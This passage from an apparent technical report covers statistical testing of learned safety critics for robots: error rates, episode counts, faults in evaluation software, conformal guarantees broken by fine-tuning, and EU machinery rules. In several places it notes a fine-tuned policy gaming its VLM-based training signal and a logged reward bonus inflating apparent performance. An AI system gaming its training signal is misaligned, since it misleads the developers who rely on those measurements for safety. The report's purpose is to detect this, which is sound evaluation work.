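Overall accuracy, the share of states that a critic classifies correctly, is a poor measure of safety because doomed states are usually rare. If 2 per cent of the states a policy visits are doomed, a critic that classifies every state as safe is still 98 per cent accurate.

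A more useful critic might miss 5 per cent of the doomed states and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the safe ones. Fine-tuning might then teach the policy a faster route close to the boundary, so that 20 per cent of the states it visits are doomed, while the critic stays the same.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Doomed states | 200 | 2,000 |
| False-safe errors | 10 | 100 |
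| Safe states wrongly rejected | 490 | 400 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of accepted states that are doomed | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The accuracy and the 5 per cent miss rate are the same in both columns, but the critic makes ten times as many false-safe errors. A developer therefore also needs the number of errors per 10,000 states that the robot actually visits. The true increase could be even larger, because gaming would raise the miss rate too.

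The developer should also calculate the miss rate for each kind of harm. If 180 of the original 200 doomed states lead to collisions and 20 lead to spills, a critic with 10 errors could catch every collision and miss half the spills.

### How many clean runs are enough

A test with no failures in 200 episodes shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a robot's failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent. If the robot fails in a proportion p of its episodes, the chance of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is just under 5 per cent when p is 1.5 per cent and n is 200. A robot that passes this test and does 100 jobs a day could still fail more than once a day. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

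A single failure in the 200 episodes raises the limit to 2.35 per cent. Fixing the fault produces a new policy, whose count of clean episodes starts from zero, so rerunning only the failed episode is not enough to restore the earlier limit.

Showing that a change has made a robot worse takes more episodes still. To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, the number needed before the change, and again after it, is approximately:

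n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise, with a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Rise in the failure rate | Episodes before | Episodes after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| 20% to 40% | 80 | 80 |

Tests on real robots often have only 15 to 50 runs per condition, so they would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate from 2 to 4 per cent. As the last row shows, 80 runs before a change and 80 after can detect a doubling if the developer starts each run close to a hazard, where failures are common. These staged runs can show that the boundary has moved, but not how often the robot will fail at ordinary work. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the staged test after every change and to run thousands of ordinary episodes in simulation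 before a release.

These figures apply to one fixed policy and assume that its episodes are independent. To compare two training methods, the developer also has to count training runs, because the same method can produce a safe policy with one random seed and an unsafe one with another. In the constant-score experiment on MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming tested ten policies without a VLM and fifteen with the constant, for 200 episodes each. If all 5,000 episodes had been independent, the experiment could have detected a difference as small as about 3.4 percentage points. The researchers treated each training run as one observation, which raised the smallest detectable difference to 13.3 points.

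Using few policies can also exaggerate an effect. When Tetteh and Fleming tested camera positions with three policies, the CLIP score from the driver's view dropped by 0.80 standard deviations before a collision, compared with 0.45 when they used ten.

### Numbers that need a partner

Cost means little without a measure of task progress, since a robot can lower its cost by hardly moving. False-safe errors should likewise be reported with needless stops, because a stricter threshold reduces the errors but usually increases the stops.

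Completed hazards belong beside hazards that the robot almost completed, so that clumsiness doesn't pass for refusal.

An average over training seeds should come with the result for each seed, because the customer receives only one of the trained policies. An average violation rate of 5 per cent could come from ten similar policies, or from nine that never violate the constraint and one that violates it in half its runs.

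Finally, the tests should compare the training signal with one that training never used, such as a contact sensor when a VLM supplies the training signal. The comparison can expose gaming of the training signal. After deployment, it can also reveal camera problems, because a moved camera can make the VLM misjudge what it sees without affecting the contact sensor.

### Four faults in the test software

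A well-designed test can still give the wrong answer if the software doesn't run it as the developer intended. Tetteh and Fleming found four such faults, none of which produced an error message, in an evaluation pipeline built with common tools in this field (Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and MetaDrive).

The scenarios meant to be new were repeats of training scenarios. The researchers had reserved scenario numbers from 10,000 upwards for testing, but the software wrapped large numbers back to the start. With the traffic held fixed, scenario 10,007 was identical to scenario 7, which the policy had trained on. Tetteh and Fleming left this fault in place for every method in the constant-score experiment, so their comparison between methods still holds, but the accident rates are probably lower than they would be on unfamiliar roads.

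MetaDrive also generated new traffic whenever a scenario restarted. Two runs of the same policy in the same scenario differed at all 1,000 steps, so a developer comparing a policy before and after fine-tuning would also have been comparing two sets of traffic. Switching off the random traffic made the runs identical.

The hardware also made a difference. Five replays on the kind of machine that made the original recordings matched them exactly, but none of seven replays on other machines did. A developer who changes computers between two tests could mistake the effect of the hardware for a change in the policy.

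The last fault was that the logged reward included the bonus for matching the safe captions. In nine FormulaOne runs, the bonus made up more than 99 per cent of the logged total, while the reward for driving was about the same as without the VLM. A developer who relied on the log would have mistaken the bonus for a large improvement in driving.

A few short checks can expose all four faults: comparing a test scenario with the training scenario it might duplicate, running one policy twice from the same start, replaying a stored run on each new machine, and recalculating the reward without any bonus.

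### A guarantee for a learned safe set

Counting failures can also provide a formal guarantee for a learned boundary. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, begin with a learned value function and its fallback policy. They draw N random states from the region that the value function marks as safe, simulate the fallback policy from each one, and count the k runs that fail. They then find an ε for which:

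Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing from i = 0 to k

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. If that chance is at most β, we can be at least 1 − β confident that no more than a fraction ε of the region is doomed. When k is 0, the formula becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which is the calculation used for the 200 clean episodes.

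Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction with held-out examples gives the same formula, so a conformal guarantee for a learned safe set is no stronger than one obtained by careful counting.

In one test, Lin and Bansal simulated three cars that had to avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. Of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision, so at least 99.979 per cent of the region was safe, with 90 per cent confidence. An earlier version of the method had to shrink the region until it contained no sampled failures. By accepting 99.974 per cent safety instead of 99.999 per cent, Lin and Bansal could certify a region about 45 per cent larger. The larger region allows considerably more freedom of movement, but the permitted share of unsafe states is 26 times higher.

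The check can also show that a boundary is unusable. Lin and Bansal could not certify any region at 99.99 per cent for a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones. They retrained the value function on the outcomes of simulated runs and could then certify a sizeable region.

All of this depends on a simulator that can start from any state and predict what will happen next. For a robot with a camera, the developer would also need realistic images for every sampled state or have to trust a world model's predictions. The guarantee covers the simulated system, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, applies conformal prediction to value functions learned with reinforcement learning. Checking these functions is especially useful because the critic's score may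 differ from the safety that its fallback policy achieves.

### Why fine-tuning breaks the guarantee

Lin and Bansal's guarantee applies to states drawn at random in the same way as the test states, but a robot doesn't choose its states at random. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the sampled states are doomed but marked as safe, and that all of them lie in a narrow gap beside a shelf. If fine-tuning teaches the robot a shortcut through the gap, and it then spends 5 per cent of its time in these states, it meets them 50 times as often as the test did. The guarantee still holds for randomly drawn states, but it no longer applies to the states the robot visits in its work.

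When the test data come from the policy's own runs, the guarantee can fail. Conformal prediction assumes that old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update violates this assumption. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), even changing the safety margin can violate it, because robots then behave differently.

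One remedy is to add an allowance for the change in the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* sets the clearance for the next policy at:

new radius = measured radius + L · (largest change in the policy)

The measured radius comes from runs of the old policy, and L limits how much a change in the policy can increase the prediction error. If the measured radius is 0.30 m, L is 2 m and the policy changes by at most 0.05, the new radius is 0.40 m. Runs of the new policy then give a new measurement. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar allowance. A reliable L would be hard to find for a VLA, because a little fine-tuning can completely change what the robot does in some scenes.

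A developer could also give more weight to old runs that resemble the new policy's behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate in high-dimensional spaces, and camera images have many dimensions.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts a filter's threshold while the robot works. After each step, it compares the critic's safety value for the previous state with its value after the next observation, and uses the difference to correct the threshold. This can help when conditions change gradually, but the guarantee covers only the average rate of actions that the critic rates as unsafe. Handling broken glass, for example, doesn't count towards that rate if the critic doesn't rate it as unsafe.

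Formal verification aims to prove a property for a whole region of states rather than test a sample of them. The method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) searches for states that contradict a learned value function and uses them to correct it. But the proof applies to a model of the robot, learned from data, under one policy, so after fine-tuning it still describes the old policy rather than the new one.

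It is usually most practical to collect new runs and repeat the count. This takes little effort in a simulator and avoids estimating how far the policy has moved.

### What European law requires

Manufacturers who sell robots in the European Union will soon have legal reasons to keep records of such tests. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. It excludes road vehicles and some household appliances, so makers of home robots would need to check whether it covers their products.

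The regulation's list of higher-risk products includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The manufacturer can't approve these systems without a third-party assessment, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term seems to fit a critic that keeps learning on the customer's robot, but it is less clear whether it fits one whose weights stay fixed after delivery.

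Several of the regulation's requirements bear directly on learned boundaries:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to set the limits of the safety functions and consider how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.
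- Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions.
- The machine has to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year.

These requirements would make it hard to justify letting a critic update itself in a customer's kitchen without testing it again. But they don't specify a sample size or a maximum failure rate, so a manufacturer still has to decide how many episodes without a failure are enough.

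The position of a customer who fine-tunes the robot is less certain. The regulation's definition of "substantial modification" includes digital changes but is narrow. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. A literal reading might not cover fine-tuning that makes a robot less cautious if the remedy is more training.

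The rules specific to AI are still changing. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a different part of the EU's AI Act. The omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because of the move, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The omnibus doesn't postpone the regulation's start in January 2027.

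Industrial robots also have an international safety standard, ISO 10218, with a new edition from 2025. Under EU law, a product that follows a standard is presumed to meet only the legal requirements the standard covers, and only once the EU has formally listed the standard. A manufacturer with a learned safety function therefore needs to check both points before relying on ISO 10218.
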